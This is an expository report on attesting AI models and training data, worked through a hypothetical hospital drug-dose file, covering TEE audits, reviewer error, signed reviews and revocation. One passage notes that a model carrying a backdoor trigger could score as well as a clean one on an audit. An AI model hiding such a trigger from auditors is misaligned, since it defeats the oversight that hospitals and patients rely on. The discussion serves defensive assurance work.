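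### Attested audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply the same idea to testing a whole model. An auditor encrypts its test program and questions and loads them into a TEE, and the developer does the same with its model. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score and hashes of the model, the program and the questions. Later, a user who talks to a model in a TEE receives a quote showing that this model is the one that got the score.

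The arrangement suits an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The developer can't see the questions, so it can't train its model to pass them, and the auditor can't copy the model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on a GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU outside a TEE.) The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so an audit of one would not accurately describe the other. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with TEEs to reduce the cost considerably.

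This kind of audit is probably the most useful attestation the hospital could ask for, because it tests what the model tells doctors. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 dose questions and the attested score is 96%. The hospital knows that this particular model agreed with the auditor's answers 960 times. If the answers came from a current formulary and a pharmacist checked them, the score is strong evidence of the model's accuracy on questions like these. If the auditor took the answers from the supplier's faulty table, the model's answers would be marked correct when they repeated the supplier's mistakes. Chantasantitam and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of property attestation, in which the verifier gets its reference values from a trusted authority.

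A score also reflects only the model's answers to the questions in the test. The 1,000 questions probably wouldn't contain an attacker's trigger phrase, so a model with a backdoor could score as well as one without.

### Testing the right model

A test result is useful only if the tested model is the one in use. A developer could submit a carefully trained model to the auditor and sell the hospital a cheaper one, or mix up two versions by accident. Remote attestation and signed hashes are good at ruling out both problems, though they don't measure quality.

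Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers the much larger problem of how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Whatever the rule, they write, much of the difficulty is in "identifying what models, data, and code were used" so that inspectors can test them. They treat designing good rules and tests as a separate, unsolved problem. An inspector with excellent tests would learn little if the developer had a second, undeclared model.

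The same applies to checks on data. If a pharmacist checks the file with hash D and the supplier then corrects the 300 wrong doses, the corrected file has a new hash. The pharmacist's approval doesn't automatically extend to the new file, because the supplier might have changed other answers too. If the supplier also publishes a separate hash for each pair, a program can confirm that the other 9,700 are unchanged, and the pharmacist only has to read the 300 new answers.

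## What does a person's vouching add, and how often is it wrong?

A pharmacist who reads the 300 corrected answers gives the hospital information that it can't get from a quote or a provenance record. She knows, or can look up, that 5 mg is ten times too much of this drug. She may also notice a fault that a program in a TEE would miss because nobody had written a check for it, such as a question that leaves out the patient's kidney function.

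A pharmacist who rejects a dose can also explain why to the hospital by pointing to a line in the formulary, which a second pharmacist can check in a minute. If she approves a dose that later harms a patient, her employer, her professional regulator or a court can hold her responsible. Nobody can discipline a processor, although its maker may be held responsible if it is faulty.

### Evidence or assurance

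Philosophers use "testimony" to mean one person telling another that something is so, in or out of court. They disagree about why being told something gives the listener a reason to believe it.

David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) treats testimony as a kind of evidence. We believe witnesses because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts, and we trust them less when they contradict each other or have an interest in what they affirm. On this view, how far the hospital can rely on the pharmacist's approval depends on how often her past approvals were right. The earlier calculation about suppliers A and B treated a supplier's word in the same way.

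C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has checked enough reports at first hand to know that people are generally reliable. Someone who checks a dose in a formulary relies on the publisher's word, and the publisher relied on the researchers who ran the trials. A defender of Hume can reply that the hospital needs only this pharmacist's error rate on this kind of file, measured against a reference it already accepts. That is enough in practice, but it doesn't explain why the hospital should accept the reference.

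Richard Moran made a different objection in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and later in *The Exchange of Words* (2018). A footprint is evidence whatever anyone intended by it, and it becomes weaker evidence if we learn that someone put it there to convince us. People make statements deliberately, so if statements were evidence of the same kind, we should treat them like planted footprints. But we usually take a deliberate statement more seriously than a remark that slips out. Moran's explanation is that the speaker gives an assurance. She openly accepts responsibility for the truth of what she says, and a listener who believes her has a complaint against her if she is wrong.

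Critics such as Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), doubt that accepting responsibility for a statement makes it any more likely to be true. A sincere pharmacist with an outdated formulary could give her full assurance that 300 wrong doses are correct. Eavesdroppers are another difficulty. If a second hospital overhears the pharmacist telling the first that the file is correct, it seems to have just as good a reason to believe her, even though she has assured it of nothing. Moran can answer that the second hospital has no right to complain if she is wrong, but that concerns what she owes each hospital, not whether the doses are right.

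A hospital deciding whether to use the file should therefore follow Hume and look at the pharmacist's error rate. Moran's account better explains what the hospital gains from having the pharmacist's name on the approval. The name may also lower the error rate, since people who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to read more carefully, but the hospital would have to measure that effect.

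The two accounts also differ on whether a machine's report counts as testimony. If testimony is only evidence, a quote is the same kind of thing as the pharmacist's statement, with a different error rate. If testimony requires an assurance, a quote doesn't qualify, because a processor can't take responsibility for anything. Philip Nickel, in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), suggested that law or convention could assign responsibility for a machine's statements to someone else, as when one person speaks on another's behalf. Remote attestation already does this in part, since Intel certifies that a signing key belongs to a genuine processor and can answer for that statement. But Intel has told the hospital nothing about the training run, so the measurements of the developer's program are more like a thermometer reading.

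### Witnesses and notaries

People also attest to events, such as the signing of a document, without attesting to the document's content. Under England's Wills Act 1837, two witnesses must be present together when the person making a will signs it or acknowledges the signature, and the witnesses must then sign it themselves. They don't have to read the will. If it leaves someone a house that was sold years ago, the witnesses have still attested truthfully. The Act also cancels any gift in the will to a witness or a witness's spouse, which removes an obvious motive to lie about the signing.

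A notary in the United States checks who the signer is and that the signer is acting willingly. For some documents, the signer also swears in front of the notary that the contents are true, but the notary doesn't vouch for them. If the supplier swore before a notary that all 10,000 doses were correct, the notary's stamp would be genuine even if some doses were wrong. Notaries in France and Germany also draft many documents and advise the parties on their legal effect, but they would not check a drug dose either.

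### How often reviewers agree

Measuring how often a reviewer is wrong requires knowing the right answers. When nobody knows them, researchers usually measure how often reviewers agree with each other, and that agreement depends heavily on how precise the question is.

At one extreme is *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well AI models that control robots recognise and respond to hazards. Two experts independently marked 400 responses against a fixed list of points, such as whether the response identified the source of the risk. They agreed almost perfectly. The researchers reported agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

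κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In EmbodiSafety, kappa was at least 0.97 for every point on the list.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything passes. *DelegationBench* (2026) had two reviewers judge whether 200 actions by AI agents were correct. One marked 197 as correct and 3 as uncertain, and the other marked 192 as correct and 8 as incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but two people using the labels at these rates would agree on 94.56% by chance (0.985 × 0.96), so kappa was only 0.17. The reviewers had different ideas of what "correct" meant when an agent did something safer than the expected action, and the researchers decided not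 to use these labels as a measure.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the drug-dose file. If two pharmacists each rejected a random 3% of the answers without reading any, they would still agree on about 94% of them.

Open-ended judgements are much harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals and calculated how often the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better. Before any discussion, the estimated agreement was 53%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

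The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For judgements in which they reported strong confidence, agreement between researchers from different pairs rose to 68%, so the increase was not just due to partners persuading each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement on these was 77%, and the best AI model got 60%. The human figure applies to comparisons chosen for being clear-cut, and it measures agreement with other researchers, who could all be wrong about which proposal would succeed. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

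### Errors in data that experts had checked

Some of the best evidence about human error comes from benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Their makers often hire experts to check them, and other people later have strong reasons to check them again.

SWE-bench uses automated tests to check whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Many of the original tasks had faults, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. Three engineers checked each task independently, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

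OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. One of OpenAI's models had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. Of the 138, 59.4% had serious faults. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

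The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit concentrated on tasks that a model had struggled with. But it comes to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of a set that experts had "verified" was faulty. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks measure, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for low scores. Still, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task in the second audit, and "not broken" wasn't the most common verdict for any of them.

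Physics benchmarks written by experts have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. An AI model had been marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of its 202 text-only questions. The auditors blamed the question or the official answer in 86 of these cases and the model in eight. In the other four, the grading program had rejected a correct answer. The auditors also checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, written by experts in condensed matter physics, and found faults in 30.

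Some faults were missing assumptions that a specialist might fill in without noticing, and others were plain mistakes. The official answer to one question was −√2, even though the question was about the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The author had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line, which should have given 2 − √2.

The auditors could be wrong too. Two of them reviewed the same 196 questions and chose the same label for 71%. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grading program. On 22 questions, or 11%, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. Both had also seen an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which could have led them to the same wrong conclusion.

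In a more recent case, specialists made errors on problems from their own research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from world experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case.

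Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of faulty solutions, so the case doesn't yield an error rate. The experts went back to a solution when the model disagreed with it, so if an expert and the model had made the same mistake, the wrong answer would have counted as correct.

None of these rates applies directly to the drug-dose file. Looking up a dose is easier than deriving a result in quantum field theory, so a pharmacist should be wrong less often. But the hospital still has good reason to doubt that expert checking has removed every error. With little effort, it could compare the file's answers with those of a capable AI model to decide which ones a pharmacist should read again.

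### Three reviewers

The obvious remedy is to ask more people. Suppose that three reviewers each judge an answer correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

Now suppose all three reviewers look up doses in the same formulary, and their only errors come from the 10% of doses for which it is out of date. They will be wrong about the same answers, so the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one reviewer. The table applies this to the drug-dose file, assuming that reviewers misjudge right and wrong answers equally often.

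| Reviewers | Majority is right | Wrong doses approved, out of 300 | Right doses rejected, out of 9,700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 90% | 30 | 970 |
| Three, independent errors | 97.2% | 8 | 272 |
| Three, about half of errors shared | 94.2% | 17 | 559 |
| Three, all errors shared | 90% | 30 | 970 |

In the third row, a shared source misleads every reviewer on 5% of the answers, and each reviewer independently misjudges about 5.3% of the rest. A hundred reviewers with that source would still be wrong on at least 5% of the answers.

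SWE-bench Verified suggests that shared errors are common. If each of the three engineers had independently noticed 90% of the faults, and one objection had been enough to remove a task, only one faulty task in 1,000 would have got past all of them. That would be fewer than two of the original 1,699 tasks, but at least 82 faulty ones got through. Each engineer may have missed far more than 10% of the faults, or they may have missed the same ones. The auditors may also have applied a stricter standard. The hospital can't work out which explanation is right from the number of reviewers alone, so it should ask what each reviewer compared the doses with and whether they saw each other's verdicts. Discussion can still help, as it did in TASTE, if the reviewers record their own judgements first.

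### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

Companies and researchers often buy human judgements from crowd workers, who do small tasks online for a fee, and the quality varies widely. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93. Local students were right 80.8% of the time and beat crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from published studies and agreed with the human coders less often than AI models did.

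Some of these judgements may come from AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 crowd workers a survey in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. In the standard version of the survey, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so good ratings didn't keep AI users out. The researchers couldn't confirm their suspicions, but a separate study of 928 people on Prolific, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, reached a similar figure of about 9% by comparing keystrokes with the length of the answers.

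Other estimates are much higher. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers that they had used AI in some of their survey work, according to Stanford GSB. This doesn't contradict the 9%, since someone who has used AI in one survey may not use it in the next. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidently AI-written answers in up to 45% of submissions. Prolific's own study found little sign that chatbots were infiltrating surveys. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool.

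Some people who rate AI answers for a living also use AI to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors who review ChatGPT's responses. Their instructions forbid them to use AI, and some have been fired for it. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few anonymous interviews don't establish how common these practices are.

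AI help doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. In the keystroke study, the people who seemed to be cheating scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. But reviewers who rely on AI give less independent answers and take less responsibility for them. If three reviewers paste the same dose question into the same chatbot, the hospital pays for three opinions but gets only one, and the provenance record would still list "three human reviews".

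### A company's word about its own practices

Organisations vouch too, as software producers did on the US government's secure-software form. According to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, the policy was a response to the SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into federal agencies. From 2022, producers had to state that they followed NIST's guidance on secure development, and the government released a standard form for this first-party attestation in March 2024. If a producer couldn't provide the statement, the agency needed an extension from the White House budget office (OMB) to keep using the product (Inside Government Contracts).

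The statement covered only process, but it gave the government someone to hold responsible, because the form warned that a wilfully false statement could be a crime.

When Vought made the form optional in January 2026, he argued that no single method suits every agency. He also argued that the requirement had kept agencies from developing their own methods and had neglected the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies can now demand a list of a program's components instead, which a buyer can check against known vulnerabilities.

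Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under President Biden, told CyberScoop that the decision was a step backward and left nothing in the form's place. He disputed that the form was a burden, since the government had estimated that it took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. He also expected separate forms for each agency to create more paperwork. The government's estimate covers the paperwork but not the work of changing how a company develops software so that it can sign truthfully. That work is probably much greater, though getting companies to do it was the point of the policy. Neither Vought's memorandum nor Leiserson's comments include data on whether software from companies that signed was any safer, which an agency would need to judge the form.

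### Published statements about training data

Two laws now require AI developers to make public statements about their training data. One of them, California's AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary on its website that covers, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether synthetic data was used. The developer must also state whether it cleaned the data, and for what purpose, but does not have to say how many errors remained.

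The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, and the European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must name the main public datasets they used. For text collected from the web, they list the 10% of domains that contributed the most content, with a shorter list for small companies. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

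These summaries are first-party statements about origin and, to a lesser extent, process. They are more useful to a copyright owner who suspects a developer used a particular website than to a hospital. Neither law requires an independent auditor to check the summary before publication, and a domain list is too coarse to identify the exact file behind a model. A developer could link the summary to a signed dataset hash, but neither law requires this.

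The hospital might not get a summary of the drug-dose file. AB 2013 covers systems for use by members of the public, and its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a model that only doctors use could fall outside the law. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs takes a tiny fraction of that. The hospital would have to ask for the information in its contract with the developer.

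## What changes when a human judgement is cryptographically signed?

A pharmacist could email the hospital to say that the 300 corrected doses are right. Someone could later edit the email or claim it was about a different file, or she could deny sending it. A digital signature makes all of this harder, but it doesn't make her better at checking doses.

The in-toto maintainers' primer on the SLSA website includes a statement about a human review. It concerns one commit, which is a saved version of a software project. The primer leaves out the signatures for simplicity and explains that, in practice, whoever performed each step would sign the statement about it. If the reviewer signed this one, the hospital could rely on its fields as follows:

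| Field | Value in the example | What a valid signature shows | What rests on the reviewer's word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Hash of one commit | The statement is about this exact version | The reviewer read it |
| Predicate type | Human review, version 0.1 | The signer chose this label | A human did the review |
| Result | "PASSED" | The signer gave this verdict | The verdict is right |
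| Review link | Address of a web page | The signer gave this address | The page shows a real review |
| Timestamp | 2 April 2023, 12:34:23 UTC | The signer entered this time | The review took place then |

The statement has no field for the reviewer's name or for what the reviewer checked, so the hospital would have to get the name from the signature. The example's statement about automated tests lists the tests that passed and gives a hash of the file that configures them. The review statement has only a link, without a hash of the linked page, so whoever runs the page could rewrite the discussion without invalidating the signature. The primer's list of defined predicate types doesn't include human review, and two companies could mean different things by "PASSED".

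### Review by two trusted people

SLSA's *Source* page defines levels for how an organisation manages its source code, separate from the build levels. Level 4, the highest, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch (an official line of development). A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The author of a change can be one of the two, so perhaps only one other person has looked at it.

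The supplier could manage its table of doses this way. The reviewers would have to approve the final version, so an employee couldn't get a harmless edit approved and then alter another dose. An approval for one project or branch wouldn't carry over to another. The system would also have to show reviewers clearly what would change, for example by putting the old and new doses side by side. However, the supplier could let a "trusted robot", such as a program that imports doses from another table, make changes without review by two people.

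At level 4, the platform that hosts the code issues the attestation, and the reviewers don't have to sign anything. The hospital learns from the platform that two authorised accounts agreed to the change. One person might control both accounts, though SLSA expects the producer to prevent this. The specification acknowledges that SLSA doesn't currently address reviewers who collude, reviewers whom an attacker tricks into approving bad code, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

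### What the signature adds

If the pharmacist signs her own statement, a valid signature ties it to a key, but the hospital needs separate evidence that the key is hers, such as a Sigstore certificate for her work account. A key can also belong to a platform instead of a person. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026), which trains models and issues signed records of the training, signs everything with a single key pair that the platform manages. If a review website did the same, the signature would show only that the record came from the website. SLSA allows pseudonyms, which work well in open-source projects, where people judge a contributor by past work, but a hospital that wants to hold a pharmacist responsible needs her real name or licence number.

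The signature makes later changes to the timestamp detectable but doesn't show that the timestamp is accurate, since the pharmacist could enter last month's date. If she also has to record the signature in a public log, the date of the log entry shows that the signature existed by then, and a large gap between the two dates would look suspicious. Neither date shows when she read the answers.

The hash identifies exactly which bytes the statement is about, provided the hash function is sound. SHA-1, an older function that many software projects still use, has the same kind of weakness as MD5. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* warns that an attacker could use this weakness to replace the harmless file that people reviewed with a malicious one.

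The pharmacist would also find it hard to deny having signed, but could still claim that someone stole the key or used an unlocked computer. A public log weakens the excuse of theft for any signature made before the alleged theft. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems, goes too far in claiming that signing a hash of the audit documents prevents both the certifier and the operator from later denying the conditions of approval. The signature fixes the wording of the conditions, but a signer can still deny having made it.

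The hospital also has to check more than the signature. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) simulated nine ways in which misleading evidence could get an AI system released, such as reusing a test result from an earlier version. One program accepted any signed, passing record for each required check, and it stopped three of them. A second program stopped eight by also checking who was allowed to sign, which versions of the files the record covered and how old the record was. The experiment assumed that the keys were safe and that authorised signers reported honestly, so it doesn't show how either program would handle a pharmacist who signs without reading.

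### What rests on the pharmacist's word

Suppose the log shows that the pharmacist signed 300 approvals in ten minutes, one every two seconds. She may have approved them without reading, or she may have read them over the afternoon and signed them together at the end. The hospital could test this better by adding 20 deliberately wrong doses to the file before she sees it. If she approves all 20, she probably isn't reading, and if she catches 18, the hospital has a rough estimate of her error rate.

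The signature doesn't show whether she used AI, either. In May 2026, Linux kernel developers argued about a bot that had added a "Reviewed-by" tag, a line of plain text crediting a reviewer, to a proposed change. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, Ryabitsev (2026) objected that the tag implies agency and is a "binding responsibility" for the change. Another objection was practical: many tools send follow-up messages about the code to the reviewer's address, where a bot's developer might never see them. The kernel's rules, quoted in Corbet (2026) from the same thread, describe the tag as "a statement of opinion" and use the word "I". One developer took this to exclude software, while another, Guenter Roeck, wanted an explicit rule.

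The Linux kernel project already had an explicit rule for a different tag, "Signed-off-by". According to its documentation, AI agents must not add this tag, because only humans can legally certify that they have the right to contribute the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy came with Linux 7.0, after maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every change and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools.

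A signature can't enforce such rules, because a script with access to the pharmacist's key produces the same signature as she does. Some formats, such as Distrust's *SigRev Spec*, a draft format for signed code reviews, cover both human and automated reviews without trying to separate them. The hospital could at least ask the pharmacist to declare any AI help in the statement she signs. She could still lie, but the false statement would be signed in her name.

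### A record for one dose

A more useful record than "PASSED" would let the hospital see what the pharmacist decided about each answer and why. In this invented example, an answer in the file gives 5 mg for a patient who should get 0.5 mg. The pharmacist approved it in March by mistake and corrects herself in June:

```
{
  "item": { "sha256": "a41d..." },
  "question": "Does this dose agree with the formulary cited below?",
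  "verdict": "no",
  "confidence": 0.98,
  "grounds": [{
    "kind": "source text",
    "source": "national formulary, 2026 edition, page 212",
    "sha256": "5be0...",
    "quote": "0.5 mg once daily",
    "foundBy": "signer"
  }],
  "signer": "pharmacist, licence 48213",
  "time": "10 June 2026, 14:05 UTC",
  "replaces": { "sha256": "90c2..." }
}
```

The item's hash should cover the question and the answer together, since an answer of 5 mg may be right for one patient and wrong for another. The hash also prevents a verdict from staying attached to text that has since changed. *Arya Forge* (Bhatnagar and Marla, 2026) describes this problem in training data for financial models, where a record can keep its "PASS" flag after someone has edited the answer. Software that compares hashes would detect the edit.

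The question matters because readers can mistake a correct verdict for the answer to a different question. It is easier to check whether a dose agrees with the formulary than whether it is safe for a particular patient, and a hospital shouldn't treat a yes to the first as a yes to the second.

The confidence is the pharmacist's own estimate of how likely her verdict is to be right. If she gives 98% on 200 answers, about four of those verdicts should turn out wrong. If a later check finds 20 wrong, she was overconfident, and the hospital should treat her 98% as closer to 90%. She can't lower the figures afterwards without invalidating the signatures.

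The hash under "grounds" identifies the edition of the formulary she used. When a new edition comes out, a program can find every verdict that relied on the old one and ask her to check those doses again. If she leaves the edition out, the program can't find the verdict. Omissions like this are common in software. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public data pipelines, reusing earlier results whenever the inputs declared by the developers were unchanged. For 3.3% of the changes, they reused at least one result even though undeclared code or settings had changed. The problem affected 31% of the pipelines. It also accounts for the one scenario in their experiment that got past every check.

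### Recording the grounds

An audit of test datasets is a good model for the "grounds" field. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, which is used to test programs that classify recordings such as heart traces, back to their sources. They found that 52 of the datasets did not pose a real prediction problem. One set of recordings, for example, came from an experiment on whether a pig's airway pressure could reveal bleeding, but the archive uses it to test whether a program can tell which of 52 pigs a recording came from. Every label could be correct, and a high score would still be little evidence that the program can detect bleeding.

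Every value in the audit has a tag for the kind of evidence behind it. The same tags would suit the drug-dose file:

| Tag | Kind of evidence | Equivalent for a drug dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | A passage in a source | A line in the formulary |
| D | A property calculated from the data itself | Two answers that give different doses for the same question |
| R | The auditor's inference from S or D | A child's dose worked out from a dose per kilogram |
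| I | An inference about intended use | An assumption that the hospital treats only adults |

The hospital can check a quoted line quickly, but it would need a second pharmacist to judge an inference. The tags let it decide which verdicts to send for that second opinion. A tag is also more specific than a general label such as "verified". Bhatnagar and Marla found that an older version of their software marked calculations as "independently_verified" after running the same calculation a second time, which would have repeated any error in the program. They replaced the repeat run with a separately written calculation.

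When the sources didn't answer a question, Swelam and colleagues recorded the value as unknown and wrote down what was missing. They treated a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin as a defect. When they checked whether each dataset's test examples were independent of its training examples, they found a problem in 41 datasets and couldn't tell for another 65. A form that allowed only yes or no would have hidden those 65. They were less strict about whether a dataset posed a real task, and counted four undocumented datasets as real. A pharmacist who can't find a dose in the formulary should likewise be able to answer "unknown", and nobody should count that as an approval.

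AI agents did much of this work. One agent read the sources and drafted the entries, a second checked the draft against the sources, two more rechecked the verdicts, and a fifth reconciled their results. The human researchers decided cases where the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. An "S" tag therefore doesn't always mean that a person read the passage, which is why the example record has a "foundBy" entry. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes a similar practice for notes on genetics papers. Each claim points to the text that supports it, and a reviewer or an AI flags judgements that a reader might dispute. Its pilot covered only six papers and one annotator, so it shows that people can keep such records but not that doing so reduces mistakes.

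Writing out the grounds for each judgement takes time, and 10,000 full records may be too many. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for curating data on battery ageing, saves effort by automatically accepting minor details when the software's confidence is high enough. Details that identify the battery, such as its chemistry, almost always go to a person, who sees the exact supporting text and ticks a final attestation. The hospital could ask for full records on high-risk drugs and shorter ones for other drugs.

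### Cancelling a key

"Revocation" can mean cancelling a key, withdrawing a judgement, or undoing the judgement's effect on a model.

If someone steals the pharmacist's key, she has to cancel it so that nobody accepts new signatures made with it, but her earlier verdicts may still be right. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) makes the same distinction for university degrees. A university may have to revoke a digital certificate because an attacker compromised the way it was signed, but the graduate still has the degree. The pharmacist could sign her old verdicts again with a new key after confirming that they were hers.

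With Sigstore there is usually no long-lived key to revoke, so after a compromise the signer would have to secure her account and check the log for signatures she didn't make.

### Withdrawing a judgement

The pharmacist who approved 5 mg in March has a sound key and a wrong verdict. Deleting the March record would hide the fact that people had relied on it. In an append-only log, she leaves it in place and adds new entries:

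| Date | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 3 March | The pharmacist signs "yes" for the 5 mg answer |
| 9 June | She withdraws that record after a colleague questions it |
| 10 June | She signs "no", in a record that replaces the one from March |

Each new entry changes a hash that depends on all the earlier ones, so anyone who kept an old copy of that hash can detect a deletion. A developer who fine-tuned a model on 20 April can show that the approval still stood at the time, but one who did so on 20 June can't. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, also corrects its history only by adding entries. It blocks an agent from acting if its information about revocations is too old.

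Reading through a log for every dose would be slow. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a quicker way to check digital credentials such as diplomas and licences, and it could also work for the pharmacist's records. Each credential contains the address of a status list and a position in it, such as 94,567. A verifier downloads the list, checks its signature, and reads the bit at that position. In a revocation list, a 1 means the credential has been revoked.

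The standard list has room for 131,072 credentials in 16 kilobytes, so all 10,000 of the pharmacist's records would fit. If only a handful are revoked, the list compresses to a few hundred bytes. Because the verifier downloads the whole list, the publisher can't see which record the verifier is checking.

Longley and colleagues also allow suspension, which the issuer can reverse, while revocation is permanent. The pharmacist could suspend her March record on 9 June while she looked up the dose, and revoke it on 10 June. Someone other than the issuer can control the list, so a hospital could arrange for her employer to revoke records after she leaves. A single bit can't record a reason, so readers still need the log to find out why she changed her mind.

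Both methods work only if the relying party checks for revocations. Bhatnagar and Marla's software looks for a revocation date in the approvals it already has, but doesn't search for revocations elsewhere. If the pharmacist withdrew an approval and nobody updated the software's copy, the software would still release the dataset.

### Undoing the effect on a model

When the pharmacist withdraws her approval, a log gains an entry or a status bit changes from 0 to 1. The weights of the model that the developer trained in April do not change, so the model still has the same hash. The quote from its training run is also still valid.

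The records do help the developer identify which examples to remove. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes software that tracks who contributed to each line of a dataset. Revoking a contributor sets a flag, and a separate command deletes the flagged lines from the data file. In a test on 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor had worked on 99 of them. Without this tracking, a developer would have had to discard all 10,000 to remove that person's work.

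Removing what a model has learned is much harder. Xue fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers from Wikipedia, then tried to make it forget the material from each of three contributors. Xue used a form of machine unlearning that trains the model further to make the unwanted answers less likely. Before unlearning, the model could reconstruct 76% of answers from partial prompts. Afterwards, it could reconstruct 50%, 79% and 88% of the three contributors' answers. The comparison is rough, because Xue gives one starting figure for all three and ran each test only once, but the model clearly retained much of the material. It also got worse at the material it was supposed to keep, with perplexity rising from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0.

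Xue suggests that Wikipedia is especially hard because the same facts appear in many people's contributions. Drug doses could have the same problem, since the starting model may have been trained on a website with the wrong dose before the developer fine-tuned it.

A simpler option for the developer of the drug-dose model is to fine-tune the starting model again on the corrected file, which would take about an hour for a model of the size discussed earlier. The new model would never have been trained on the withdrawn answers, though it could still get those doses wrong. Retraining a large model from scratch could take months and be very expensive.

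The new model has a new hash, so the hospital needs a new quote and new test results. The hospital also has to replace the old model on every computer that runs it. The developer's signature on the old file will still pass every check unless the developer also revokes it.

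## What goes wrong when one word covers all three?

After the pharmacist withdraws her approval, the developer could still truthfully call the old drug-dose model "attested", because the quote from the training run and the signature on the file remain valid. The hospital could easily conclude that someone still vouches for the doses. The word has caused similar trouble in open-source software, in an argument over a hacked AI library and in the debate over a European law.

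### The Ultralytics attack

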